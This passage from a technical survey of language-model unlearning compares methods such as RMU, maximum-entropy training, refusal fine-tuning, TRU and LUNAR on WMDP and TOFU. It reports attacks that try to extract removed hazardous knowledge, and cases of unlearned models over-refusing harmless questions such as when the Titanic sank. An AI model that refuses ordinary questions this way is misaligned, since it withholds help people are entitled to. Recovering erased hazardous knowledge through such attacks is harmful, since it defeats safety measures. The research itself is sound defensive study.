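| Circuit breakers, retrained | 2.9 | 18.0 | 89.2 | 66.6 |
| RepBend | 3.0 | 3.3 | 89.2 | 65.9 |

NPO was the best of these methods against attackers who can only write prompts, but the worst against attackers who can access the model's internals. Yousefpour and colleagues explain that NPO acts only on outputs and leaves intact the internal process that can produce a harmful answer. RepBend did best overall, though it lowered ability by about one point. They tuned RepBend by searching over learning rates, step counts and loss weights, so part of its lead may come from that tuning.

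Most of NPO's heavy over-refusal came from the retain data rather than the target-free loss. NPO complied with 76.0% of the harmless jailbreak-like requests without that data and 43.2% with it. The retain data seems to have contained many refusals, since ordinary training on it alone cut Llama-3's compliance with plain harmful requests from 22.2% to 1.6%.

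## Sending forgotten content to a meaningless destination

A neutral destination fixes the end point of training in advance without supplying an answer, so nobody has to write replacement answers. Because the end point is fixed, the forget loss usually has a minimum where training can stop.

### A random vector inside the model

The best-known method of this kind is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues released together with WMDP. They wanted to remove knowledge useful for biological and cyber attacks without training on the test questions. Let $h_t$ be the trained model's representation of token $t$ at one chosen layer. The forget loss is

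$$L_f = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \|h_t - c\,u\|^2\Big]$$

where $u$ is a random vector of length one and $c$ is a positive number. The program draws $u$ once, before training, so every token of every forget text heads for the same point. The retain loss is the squared distance between the trained and original models' representations of ordinary text, multiplied by a weight $\alpha$.

The gradient of the forget loss with respect to $h_t$ is $2(h_t - cu)$, which shrinks as $h_t$ approaches $cu$ and is zero when they are equal.

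Li and colleagues computed the loss at layer 7 of Zephyr-7B and Mixtral-8x7B and at layer 15 of Yi-34B. They updated weights only in that layer and the two before it, and only in the small neural networks that transform each token's vector. The forget set consisted of the biology papers on which the WMDP questions are based and hacking-related passages from GitHub. For the retain set, they collected texts on general biology and programming but got better results with Wikipedia, because texts similar to the forget set can reteach the model the knowledge being removed. They set the retain weight $\alpha$ to 1,200 and $c$ to 6.5 for Zephyr, 350 and 300 for Yi, and 1,600 and 300 for Mixtral.

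| Model | WMDP biology (%) | WMDP cyber (%) | MMLU (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 7.33 → 7.10 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 7.65 → 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 8.30 → 8.17 |

Three older methods did much worse than RMU on Zephyr. None lowered the biology score below 43.8%, and each lowered the MMLU score by at least 6.9 points. RMU reduced the average MMLU score only slightly, but its score on the virology questions collapsed, and further training on the cyber forget texts restored the cyber knowledge.

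In the first version of the method, before switching to a random vector, Li and colleagues subtracted the model's representation of "You are an expert at" some hazardous topic from its representation of "You are a novice at" the same topic. They then pushed the representations of forget texts in the resulting direction, which was supposed to represent not knowing. Later tests showed that the direction didn't matter. The method worked because it made the representations much longer, and random vectors of the same length did equally well. On Yi-34B, the length of the representations of hazardous text rose sharply after about 200 training steps, while representations of harmless biology and programming texts stayed about the same length.

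The layers after the edited one have presumably never received anything like these vectors, which would explain why the model often produces nonsense. Li and colleagues ran an automated attack that searches for a string of characters to make a model comply. The attack extracted an answer from the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps, but after 2,500 steps the unlearned model still produced strings such as "A More A More". They tried only one biology question and one cybersecurity question.

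Although RMU chooses the direction $u$ at random, two runs with different random seeds send forgotten content in fairly similar directions. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes drawing each entry of $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 before scaling, so no entry is negative. For two such vectors with thousands of entries, the average product of matching entries is about $1/4$ and the average square is about $1/3$, so their cosine is close to $0.75$. If the entries were drawn uniformly between $-1$ and $1$, the vectors would be nearly at right angles.

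Researchers often call RMU untargeted, and it fits Yuan and colleagues' definition because nobody specifies what the model will say. But its loss has a fixed internal target, which is a single point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. The choice of point can also have side effects. When *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaced the random vector with one representing truthfulness, the model both forgot the content and became more truthful.

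### Variants of RMU

RMU depends heavily on $c$. In middle and late layers, the representations of forget texts are often already longer than $c$, and the loss then fails to converge. Adaptive RMU makes the target's length proportional to that of the original representation. Another variant, which *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* calls RSV, adds random noise to the original representation, so each token's target is near its original representation. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that RMU perturbs all features of a representation, whether or not they carry the unwanted knowledge, and proposes a selective version.

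Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, changed the distance in the forget loss to $1 - \cos(h_t, u)$, which is zero when the representation points along $u$, whatever its length. This removes the scale $c$ and makes the destination a ray instead of a point. They also used a reinforcement learning rule to adjust $\alpha$ during training, because the best value varied so much between models.

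This design assumes that direction matters and length doesn't, the reverse of what Li and colleagues found. Its results are mixed. Atil and colleagues multiply a forgetting score on WMDP by an MMLU score, after correcting both for guessing. On Mistral-7B, their method scored 0.43, against 0.40 for RMU and 0.28 for the original model. It also beat RMU on Qwen2.5-7B (0.33 against 0.30) and Olmo3-7B (0.35 against 0.28). On Llama-3.1-8B it scored 0.00, which happens when MMLU accuracy is no better than guessing. The method therefore seems to have wrecked that model, as Adaptive RMU did to Mistral.

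The RMU-style loss reduced toxicity by only 2–3%. Atil and colleagues attribute this to the direction separating toxic from harmless text changing between layers, which they found by training simple classifiers on the representations at different layers. For most pairs of layers, the cosine similarity between the two directions was below 0.5. Their toxicity loss therefore uses a separate direction $w_i$ at each of nine layers and penalises $(h_i \cdot w_i)^2$, where $h_i$ is the representation of the text's last token at layer $i$. This loss reduced toxicity by 6–24%.

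That loss has no fixed target. It is zero for any representation at a right angle to $w_i$, so it constrains only one direction in thousands. It is more like circuit breakers than RMU, but unlike circuit breakers, it removes a component that all toxic texts share.

### Equal probability for every token

Yuan and colleagues put the destination in the output. Because a retrained model's answers are unpredictable and often invented, they proposed imitating a model whose behaviour on the forget set is known in advance, namely one with random weights. It has never seen any data, so it can't leak any, and it guesses every token with roughly equal probability. For a vocabulary of $K$ tokens, the loss at each position is the KL divergence from the model's distribution $P$ to the uniform distribution $U$:

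$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, U) = \sum_v p_v \log \frac{p_v}{1/K} = \log K - H(P)$$

The entropy of $P$, $H(P) = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$, measures how spread out the probabilities are. Minimising the loss is the same as maximising entropy, which gives the method its name. For Llama 2, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the maximum entropy is $\log 32{,}000 \approx 10.4$ nats.

The derivative of the loss with respect to a token's score $z_j$ is $p_j(\log p_j + H)$, so a training step lowers the scores of tokens with a probability above $e^{-H}$ and raises the others. When all probabilities are equal, every derivative is zero and the scores stop changing. In this sense, Yuan and colleagues call the objective better defined than gradient ascent, whose loss has no lowest value.

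They tested it by trying to remove facts about 20 real people that Llama-3-8B-Instruct had learned well in its original training. Forget efficacy measures how little the replies resemble the old answers, and model utility measures performance on questions about other people. All the methods below include an ordinary retain loss.

| | Forget efficacy | Model utility | Average of five general tests | TriviaQA |
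|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| NPO | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

Only maximum entropy mostly preserved the model's ability to answer TriviaQA's short factual questions, which are close in format to the forget set. It also held up when Yuan and colleagues removed TOFU's fictitious authors in nine successive rounds of 10% each. The forgetting score is less informative than the other columns because any text unlike the old answer scores well, and readability on the forget set isn't measured, so even gibberish does very well.

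### Flattening only the likeliest tokens

Yuan and colleagues apply the loss at every position, including the words of the question. Most of those words carry nothing secret. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters*, restrict it in two ways. A separate language model marks the sensitive spans in each answer, and the loss acts on only the first three tokens of each span, on the theory that an answer that starts differently will also continue differently. At those positions it acts on only the 5,000 tokens that the original model ranked highest:

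$$L = \frac{1}{K'}\sum_{i \in \text{top } K'} (z_i - m)^2$$

Here $K' = 5{,}000$ and $m$ is the average score over the whole vocabulary. Making these scores equal removes the differences among the most likely tokens, and choosing a low $m$ removes their advantage over the rest. The remaining tokens keep their original pattern. A KL term keeps the model's predictions on the non-sensitive words close to the original ones.

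When Llama-2-7B had to forget 5% of TOFU's authors, the method reached a forget quality of 0.71 and a utility of 0.624, close to a retrained model's 0.627. An earlier method that maximises entropy over the full vocabulary scored 0.002 and 0.511. Vocabulary size can't explain that gap, because Zhai and colleagues found in a separate test that flattening all tokens produced about the same forgetting as flattening 5,000, but took more compute. Flattening only the top token reduced utility to about 0.0001.

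### An "unknown" state that triggers a refusal

A model that replies with noise is of little use to someone who asks an innocent question about a deleted subject. In *Distinguishable Deletion* (ICML 2026), Yang, Yu and colleagues train the model to enter a meaningless but recognisable "unknown" state on forgotten content. Software detects this state and replaces the reply with a refusal.

The detector relies on a quantity from physics called free energy, which they calculate from the model's scores:

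$$E = -\log \sum_v e^{z_v}$$

A confident prediction has at least one very high score, so its energy is low. During training, the loss penalises forget-set tokens whose energy is below a margin $m_u$ and retain-set tokens whose energy is above a margin $m_r$. Both margins come from the original model's scores. $m_u$ is computed from the energy of the lower-scoring half of the vocabulary alone, as if the model had lost its highest-scoring tokens, and $m_r$ from the energy of the higher-scoring half. On Llama-3.2-3B, these margins gave an overall score of 8.67, compared with 7.94 for margins set by hand.

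After training, the software averages the highest token energies in each reply. If the average exceeds a threshold halfway between the typical margins, the software replaces the reply with a randomly chosen refusal.

Free energy doesn't quite measure how uniform a model's output distribution is, although the conference's lay summary of *Distinguishable Deletion* describes it that way and gives a uniform distribution over the vocabulary as the goal. If a vocabulary had two tokens with scores 5 and 0, their probabilities would be 0.993 and 0.007 and the energy about −5. With scores 1 and −4, the probabilities would be the same but the energy would be about −1. A model can therefore raise its energy by lowering all its scores together, without becoming less certain. The loss also stops once the energy passes the margin, so it guarantees that the state is detectable but not that the model is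 ignorant.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B after forgetting 10% of TOFU's authors. Higher is better in each column. A language model graded the quality of the replies to forget-set questions.

| | Erasing | Retention | Quality of replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.07 | 7.46 | 6.14 |
| NPO | 6.63 | 6.61 | 1.01 |
| RMU | 6.95 | 6.71 | 0.26 |
| DPO with refusals as preferred answers | 6.12 | 6.83 | 7.28 |
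| Distinguishable Deletion | 9.55 | 7.43 | 8.68 |

The software recognised every forget-set question, with and without jailbreak attempts, while the best rival that filters inputs without changing the model recognised about 96%. The high quality score mostly reflects the prewritten refusals rather than the text the model itself generates. Anyone who runs the weights without the filter would see the model's raw output.

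The side effects were larger on other benchmarks. Zephyr-7B's WMDP biology score fell from 64.6% to 25.7%, but its MMLU score also fell, from 58.5% to 52.6%. RMU did worse in the same comparison, scoring 49.4% on MMLU, although Li and colleagues had reported a loss of only one point with gentler forgetting. On MUSE's news articles, the score for knowledge of the forgotten material dropped to 0.75, far below the retrained model's 33.3, which is too low if the aim is data removal.

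### Flattening answers to multiple-choice questions

In *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (2025), by contrast, Sun, Manakul and colleagues got a model to refuse without using a filter or training it on refusals. Their method is called DF-MCQ, for distribution flattening over multiple-choice questions.

1. The model to be changed writes 20 passages about the person it should forget.
2. A language model turns them into 300 to 400 questions with five options each. Nobody has to know the right answers.
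3. Training minimises the KL divergence from the model's probabilities for the five option letters to equal probabilities.
4. On questions about 100 celebrities, a second KL term keeps the letter probabilities as they were in the original model.

On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training took 15 minutes for each pair of people. The entropy over the five letters reached 1.61 nats, the maximum for five options, and accuracy fell from 74.3% to 18.9%. When Sun and colleagues asked open questions about the forgotten people, the model refused 92.7% of the time, typically saying that it couldn't find any information. Its answers about other people were almost as good as before.

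They attribute the refusals to the model losing its link to the facts, since chat models refuse when they have no answer. That may be right, but they also adjusted the learning rate after each epoch until the model's replies stated that it had no information, so refusal guided the training even though it was not in the loss. Qwen2.5-7B reached 88.2% only after they gave it more trainable parameters.

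Some traces of the facts seem to remain. When limited to yes or no, the model answered yes to 78% of true statements about the forgotten people, and to 58% and 66% of false ones in two test groups. There were only 23 true statements, so the difference is uncertain. The method also lowered accuracy on related subjects, such as the town where a forgotten person was born, from 76.7% to 63.2% in its own multiple-choice format. Open-ended answers about those subjects didn't get worse.

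### Choosing the destination separately from the optimiser

All these comparisons mix two choices, where the forgotten content should go and how training gets it there. Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda (2026), in *GROM*, separate them by doing without gradient descent. They edit a weight matrix $W$ in one of the model's layers by adding a matrix $P$. Running the forget and retain texts through the model once gives the vectors that enter $W$, which form the columns of $X_f$ and $X_r$. The designer specifies in a matrix $D$ how far, and in which direction, the output for each forget token should move. The best $P$ minimises

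$$\frac{w_r}{r}\|PX_r\|^2 + \frac{w_f}{s}\|PX_f - D\|^2 + \mu\|P\|^2$$

where $r$ and $s$ are the numbers of retain and forget tokens and $w_r$, $w_f$ and $\mu$ are weights. The first term keeps retain outputs in place, the second moves forget outputs by $D$, and the third keeps the edit small. The expression is quadratic in $P$, so setting its derivative to zero gives an exact solution:

$$P^* = \frac{w_f}{s}\, D X_f^\top A^{-1}, \qquad A = \frac{w_r}{r}X_rX_r^\top + \frac{w_f}{s}X_fX_f^\top + \mu I$$

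$D$ appears only once, and $A$ doesn't depend on it, so a designer could compute $A^{-1}$ once for a given layer and then try each destination with a single matrix multiplication.

Batorski and colleagues use two choices of $D$. On TOFU and MUSE, $D$ pushes each output away from the direction that favours the recorded next token, and pushes hardest on tokens that are rare in the retain set. On WMDP, where the answer is only a letter, they set every column of $D$ to the same vector $cu$, with $u$ random as in RMU. But RMU sends all forget tokens to one point, while GROM shifts each token from its original position by the same vector.

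The same solver worked with both. On TOFU with 20 forgotten authors, a small Llama model kept its utility of 0.60, against 0.56 for SimNPO. On WMDP, the edit took about 12 seconds and lowered Llama-3-8B's biology accuracy to 29% and its MMLU score from 65% to 55%. SimNPO took over 21 minutes and left MMLU at 44%. The WMDP comparison doesn't include RMU, so we can't tell from it whether an exact solution beats gradient descent towards the same random vector. GROM also didn't always keep more knowledge than SimNPO. On MUSE's news articles, its retained knowledge fell from 54.3 to 26.4, below SimNPO's 39.7.

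### Is a uniform distribution too narrow a target?

A critic could say that equal probability for every token is very unnatural output for a language model. A model trained on no text about Odalys Brennermark still gives a place name high probability after "She was born in". Under a uniform distribution, "Lisbon" is no more likely than a semicolon, so the model loses grammar, as Ji and colleagues warned.

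Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should LLMs Forget*, compared a model's predictions for facts it had memorised with its predictions for invented facts it had never seen. Entropy was substantially higher for the invented facts, so the model's predictions were flatter when it didn't know the answer. This supports raising entropy to make a model forget, but not raising it to the maximum. Their method raises entropy only on the tokens that carry the fact, and also rewards refusals.

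Zhai and colleagues tested the point more directly by changing the value they pull the top 5,000 scores toward. A uniform target was too strict and disrupted the natural pattern of scores, while the average score of the whole vocabulary gave the best balance of forgetting and utility. Even with this milder target, the probability of a text helped separate forgotten examples from ordinary unseen ones. On a scale where 0.5 means no separation, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.14 after unlearning, against 0.36 for a retrained model, because it assigned the forgotten answers lower probability than text it had never read. An observer with access to the probabilities might use this to work out what someone had asked to delete.

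But training toward an unnatural target need not greatly reduce a model's general ability. Yuan and colleagues applied the strictest version of the target to every token, and their model still kept more general ability than with gradient ascent or NPO. The retain loss probably confines most of the damage to forget-set inputs. How unnatural the target is also depends on the set of options. Someone guessing honestly among five letters would give each the same probability, and in Sun and colleagues' experiment the model's ordinary language stayed intact. A loss could also allow a range of entropies instead of requiring the maximum.

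A strict target protects against repeated questions. If flattening stops early and leaves the right answer with a probability of 1%, someone who asks 200 times has an 87% chance of seeing it. If all 32,000 tokens were equally likely, a five-token name would appear about three times in $10^{23}$ attempts. Minimising entropy instead can serve the same purpose. *Leak@k* (2025) describes a version of NPO that does this, so that the model gives one reply most of the time and rarely samples another.

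## Teaching a refusal or another written answer

A model trained only to avoid an answer still has to produce some reply, which may be useless. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from models that had unlearned WMDP's hazardous biology. After NPO, a model answered a question about bacterial secretion systems by repeating the same letter. After gradient ascent with a retain loss, another answered "When was the State of Israel established?" with a string of slashes and asterisks. Someone who sees these replies can't tell whether the answer was left out deliberately or the program is broken.

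Fluent but made-up answers can do more harm. Yuan and colleagues point out that if a model spreads falsehoods about someone who asked to be forgotten, that person may have to publish the true facts to correct them. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) describes the same problem in models that also process images. These models may stop giving the original answer but continue to make up others.

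A refusal avoids both problems because it is readable and contains no false claims about the subject. Testing is also easier because the developer knows in advance what a correct reply looks like.

Refusal training takes more preparation than suppression. *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (2026) notes that suppression methods can train on ordinary passages, such as a biography, whereas refusal training needs questions about the subject paired with refusals. A model can also be trained to give answers other than refusals. *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2024) samples five alternative answers to each question from the model and trains on those. The replies stay fluent, but the alternatives are also made up, so this version loses the protection against false claims that refusals provide.

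### Fine-tuning on "I don't know"

The simplest method, which comes from Maini and colleagues, replaces each answer in the forget set with a refusal and then trains as usual. If $D_{\mathrm{IDK}}$ is a list of refusals and $y'$ a random choice from it, the forget loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{IDK}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f,\; y'\in D_{\mathrm{IDK}}}\left[-\log p(y' \mid x;\theta)\right]$$

*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), which also uses a pool of 100 refusals, explains that variety stops the model from overfitting to a single phrase. The loss on these refusals has a minimum, unlike the loss in gradient ascent. If all 100 refusals are equally common, the minimum is $\log 100 \approx 4.6$ nats per reply, reached when the model gives each a probability of 1%.

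The old answer doesn't appear in the loss. It becomes less likely only because training makes the refusal more likely, and most of the drop happens at the first token. Suppose the old answer has 20 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.95, given the ones before it. If training cuts the first token's probability to 0.001 and leaves the rest alone, the model will almost never begin the old answer, but the average probability over the 20 tokens will fall only to 0.90.

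Yuan and colleagues found this pattern on TOFU. After they trained a model to refuse questions about 10 authors, its replies shared almost no words with its old answers. But when given the earlier words of an old answer, the model still assigned the next word an average probability of 0.60, compared with 0.09 after NPO.

### Preference training with a refusal

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the starting point for NPO, can bring the old answer back into the loss. The refusal $y'$ becomes the preferred answer and the old answer $y$ the rejected one. If $r'$ and $r$ are the ratios of their new probabilities to their original ones, the loss averages $-\frac{1}{\beta}\log \sigma(\beta \log r' - \beta \log r)$ over the forget set, and a training step moves the weights in the direction

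$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{r^\beta}{r'^\beta + r^\beta}\Big(\nabla\log p_\theta(y' \mid x) - \nabla\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\Big)\right]$$

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* that DPO can nearly stop training before the model has learned to refuse. The fraction at the front starts at one half and shrinks as the gap between $r'$ and $r$ grows, whichever of the two has moved. With $\beta = 0.5$, it drops to 0.09 when the refusal becomes 100 times more likely, but also when the old answer becomes 100 times less likely and the refusal's probability hasn't changed. In their experiments on harmful requests, when the reply already had a harmful opening, refusals were less likely after DPO than in the original model.

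### How refusals spread to other questions

The better-known problem is that the model learns to refuse too much. In TOFU, questions about forgotten and retained authors look almost the same, so training that makes "I don't know" likely for one group also makes it likely for the other. Yuan and colleagues argue that the usual retain losses are poor at preventing this, because they were designed to keep the correct answer probable and have no term that specifically lowers the probability of refusals.

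In a test with 10 forgotten authors, refusal training with an ordinary retain loss produced a model that refused almost every question about the retained authors, about real authors and about general facts. The average probability of each word in the correct answers about retained authors was still 0.74, given the words before it, so the model could still predict most of each answer but no longer started it.

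Multiple-choice tests can miss this failure. When Yuan and colleagues removed facts about 20 real people from Llama-3, the model's utility on questions about other people fell to zero, while its MMLU score dropped only from 63.8% to 62.5%.

Training small LoRA adapters instead of all the weights limited the spread. Utility stayed at 0.75 in the 10-author test, but forget efficacy was only 0.26, so the model mostly still gave the old answers.

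### Answer preservation

Yuan and colleagues' remedy is a retain loss that compares the two replies directly. For a retain-set question $x$ with correct answer $y$ and a randomly chosen refusal $y'$, the answer-preservation loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{AP}} = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{p(y' \mid x;\theta)}{p(y \mid x;\theta)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

It resembles DPO with the roles reversed, since the real answer is now the preferred one, but it needs no copy of the original model. Its gradient is

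$$\nabla L_{\mathrm{AP}} = \mathbb{E}\left[W\,\nabla\big(\log p(y' \mid x;\theta) - \log p(y \mid x;\theta)\big)\right], \qquad W = \frac{1}{1 + \left(p(y \mid x;\theta)/p(y' \mid x;\theta)\right)^{\beta}}$$

A training step therefore lowers the refusal's probability and raises the answer's, and it does so more strongly when the refusal is more likely relative to the answer. Yuan and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1. If the correct answer is $10^{20}$ times more likely than the refusal, which is possible for whole sentences, $W$ is about 0.01. It is 0.5 when the two are equally likely and 0.91 when the refusal is $10^{10}$ times more likely.

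The table gives model utility and then forget efficacy for Llama-2-7B on TOFU. Both range from 0 to 1. Utility is a harmonic mean, so it is zero if any of its components is zero.

| | 2 authors | 10 authors | 20 authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know", ordinary retain loss | 0.67 / 0.77 | 0.00 / 0.80 | 0.06 / 0.76 |
| DPO, ordinary retain loss | 0.76 / 0.53 | 0.00 / 0.82 | 0.00 / 0.80 |
| "I don't know", answer preservation | 0.76 / 0.76 | 0.75 / 0.75 | 0.75 / 0.74 |
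| DPO, answer preservation | 0.76 / 0.47 | 0.72 / 0.55 | 0.70 / 0.54 |

Answer preservation restored utility with both methods, though DPO then forgot less. In the test on real people, it raised utility on questions about others from zero to 0.53, compared with 0.61 for the original model. The model's score on TriviaQA's short factual questions still fell from 0.51 to 0.34, so answer preservation gave weaker protection on questions that were not about people in the retain set.

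The same weakness appeared when Yuan and colleagues removed 90% of TOFU's authors in nine rounds. Utility was nearly zero by the end, mainly because the model got worse at general knowledge, not at questions about the remaining authors. The retain set had shrunk with each round, and adding unrelated instructions from a public dataset to bring it up to 2,000 examples mostly fixed the problem. But someone has to choose the extra examples, and *Harmonizing Multi-Objective LLM Unlearning via Unified Domain Representation and Bidirectional Logit Distillation* (2026) still treats the refusal of valid questions as unsolved.

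### Refusals that come with reasons

Liao and colleagues think the forget set is part of the problem. In their view, target-free methods don't specify which knowledge the model should lose beyond the listed examples, or what it should do when someone asks for that knowledge. They define the unlearning scope of a text as all texts that express the same knowledge for the task at hand, including paraphrases and translations. A loss computed only on the listed examples doesn't determine where that scope ends.

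One of their examples is weaker than they suggest. They write that the NPO model, which had produced repeated letters in English, revealed the same knowledge when they asked in Spanish. But the Spanish reply they print is an invented story about a woman with inoperable tumours and contains nothing about secretion systems. The example does show that the model's behaviour changed with the language, which is a problem for a developer who wants predictable replies.

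Their method, targeted reasoning unlearning (TRU), trains the model to work out whether a question is in scope before it replies.

1. A prompt describes the kind of content to remove, for example biological information that is sensitive and harmful.
2. For each item $x$ in the forget set, a DeepSeek reasoning model writes a chain of reasoning $r$ and a refusal $s$. The prompt asks for a logical explanation and a constructive alternative, without repeating anything from the question.
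3. The model being changed trains on both parts, with special markers to separate the reasoning from the reply:

$$L_{\mathrm{target}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\log p(r_i \mid x_i;\theta) + \log p(s_i \mid r_i, x_i;\theta)\Big]$$

4. The full objective is $L_{\mathrm{target}} + \alpha L_{\mathrm{GA}}$, with $\alpha = 0.1$. Here $L_{\mathrm{GA}}$ combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set.

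Liao and colleagues include the last term because they don't believe learning a new reply removes the old knowledge. TRU therefore combines training on a written target with a term that has no target output.

A DeepSeek model graded replies from 0 to 10. Unlearning quality is the average of the scores for relevance, rejection and helpfulness on forget-set questions, and retention quality is the average of the scores for readability, specificity and logic on other questions. The table shows these averages for Zephyr-7B on WMDP's biology questions, along with ordinary accuracy.

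| | Unlearning quality | Retention quality | WMDP biology (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 2.3 | 1.7 | 39.3 | 31.9 |
| NPO | 0.1 | 1.1 | 26.6 | 23.2 |
| RMU | 1.9 | 6.5 | 31.2 | 57.1 |
| TRU | 7.0 | 4.2 | 32.7 | 45.8 |

The judge scored TRU far higher on unlearning, but those scores reward coherent, helpful refusals, which neither NPO nor RMU is designed to produce. On the ordinary tests, RMU forgot slightly more than TRU and scored 11 points higher on MMLU. Liao and colleagues call TRU's performance on these tests "comparable", which understates the gap. The retention scores are also hard to interpret, since the original model got only 4.2, well below RMU. TRU matched the original model's average, but its answers were more readable (7.1 against 5.5) and less specific (2.6 against 3.5).

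The TOFU results need even more care because Liao and colleagues measured unlearning quality on questions about real authors, which TOFU uses to check what a model has kept. In one of their published successes, the model refuses to say which actress Arthur Miller married. The model followed its instructions, since the training prompt described the scope as author profiles, but TOFU would count the same reply as damage. With 20 forgotten authors, specificity on general facts fell from 8.6 to 1.2 for their method, compared with 6.8 for NPO and 7.1 for RMU.

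The ablations are better evidence that the reasoning helps. Without it, unlearning quality on WMDP rose from 7.0 to 9.0, but specificity on other questions dropped from 2.6 to 0.15. When asked what the term *honji* means in Tendai Buddhism, the model without reasoning refused because the text supposedly contained sensitive information about pathogens, while the full model attempted an answer. So the reasoning seems to limit the spread of refusals to unrelated questions, as answer preservation does by other means.

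Without $L_{\mathrm{target}}$, the WMDP scores for unlearning and retention both fell to zero. Without $L_{\mathrm{GA}}$, both fell to 3.0, though retention on TOFU rose slightly, from 4.9 to 5.3. Removing $L_{\mathrm{GA}}$ removes the retain loss as well as gradient ascent, so this test doesn't show how much gradient ascent contributes by itself.

The wording of the scope strongly affects what the model refuses to answer. When Liao and colleagues changed "author profile" to "personal information" in the scope, the model refused to say when the first iPhone came out or when the Titanic sank, on the grounds that this might be personal information. But TRU's unlearning quality fell by less than half a point when they translated the WMDP questions into Spanish or Russian, which supports their claim that the model learned something broader than the training examples.

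DeepSeek both wrote the refusals and graded them, so its grades might have favoured its own style. Liao and colleagues checked this with Qwen as the judge and with refusals from other models, and the unlearning scores fell by only about half a point. A deeper problem is that a model has to know something about a subject to recognise questions about it. One of TRU's printed chains of reasoning, for a question about a contaminated cell culture, mentions work with *Clostridium* toxins and then rules out discussing it. This is a strange kind of reasoning to teach if the aim is for the model to lose the knowledge.

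### Using the model's own way of declining

Most chat models can already decline a question, so a method can make them decline questions about forgotten content without training on any refusal text. *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called LUNAR, which does this by changing internal activations.

*TULIP* (2026) sets out the formula. Let $a(x)$ be the output, for input $x$, of the small neural network inside one chosen layer, and $a^{\mathrm{ref}}(x)$ the same output in the original model. The program first collects reference prompts $D_{\mathrm{ref}}$ that the model already declines to answer, such as harmful requests or questions about things that don't exist. It then computes the average difference between these and the forget set:

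$$v = \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[a^{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\left[a^{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\right]$$

Training moves every forget-set activation by $c$ times this vector and keeps the retain-set activations in place:

$$L_{\mathrm{LUNAR}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\left\|a(x) - a^{\mathrm{ref}}(x) - c\,v\right\| + \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_r}\left\|a(x) - a^{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\right\|$$

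With $c = 1$, the average activation for the forget set equals the average for the declined prompts. Unlike RMU, LUNAR preserves the differences between forget-set questions and shifts their activations together to a region where the later layers already produce a sensible refusal. The reference prompts presumably affect the refusal's tone, since a model declines a request for a weapon differently from a question about a fictional town.

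LUNAR changes only the last weight matrix in that small network, which Shen and colleagues say makes it 20 times more efficient. The network's output is linear in this matrix, so the problem is close to the one that GROM solves without gradient descent. Shen and colleagues report that LUNAR scores 2.9 to 11.7 times better than earlier methods on a combined measure of forgetting and retained ability, and that its replies are coherent and fit the question. They also found it robust to attackers with full access to the model.

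The justification in *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* is less convincing. The paper describes the goal as imitating a retrained model, and predicts that such a model would state openly that it can't answer. But Yuan and colleagues' retrained model mostly made things up. LUNAR's refusals may well be better for users than made-up answers, but they aren't evidence that the model behaves as if it had never seen the data.

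### Pulling toxic text toward harmless text

Training can also use a written answer to shape the model's representations without teaching the model to give that answer. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of data as DPO, with a harmless and a toxic continuation for each prompt. DPO changes how likely the two continuations are, whereas the paper's method, REPO, is meant to make the model's representations of them indistinguishable.

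It adds a small neural network, called a discriminator, after the last layer. For each token, the discriminator estimates the probability $q_t$ that the token belongs to a toxic continuation. Its loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{dom}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|s|}\sum_t \Big(d\log q_t + (1-d)\log(1-q_t)\Big)\right]$$

where $s$ is the text and $d$ is 1 for toxic texts and 0 for harmless ones. The discriminator trains to lower this loss, and the language model trains to raise it. A single pass can do both, because the program reverses the sign of the gradient between the two. The language model's full objective is

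$$\min_\theta\; \alpha L_{\mathrm{retain}} - (1-\alpha)L_{\mathrm{dom}}$$

where $L_{\mathrm{retain}}$ is the KL divergence from the original model on harmless continuations. Without it, the model could make the two groups match by ruining both.

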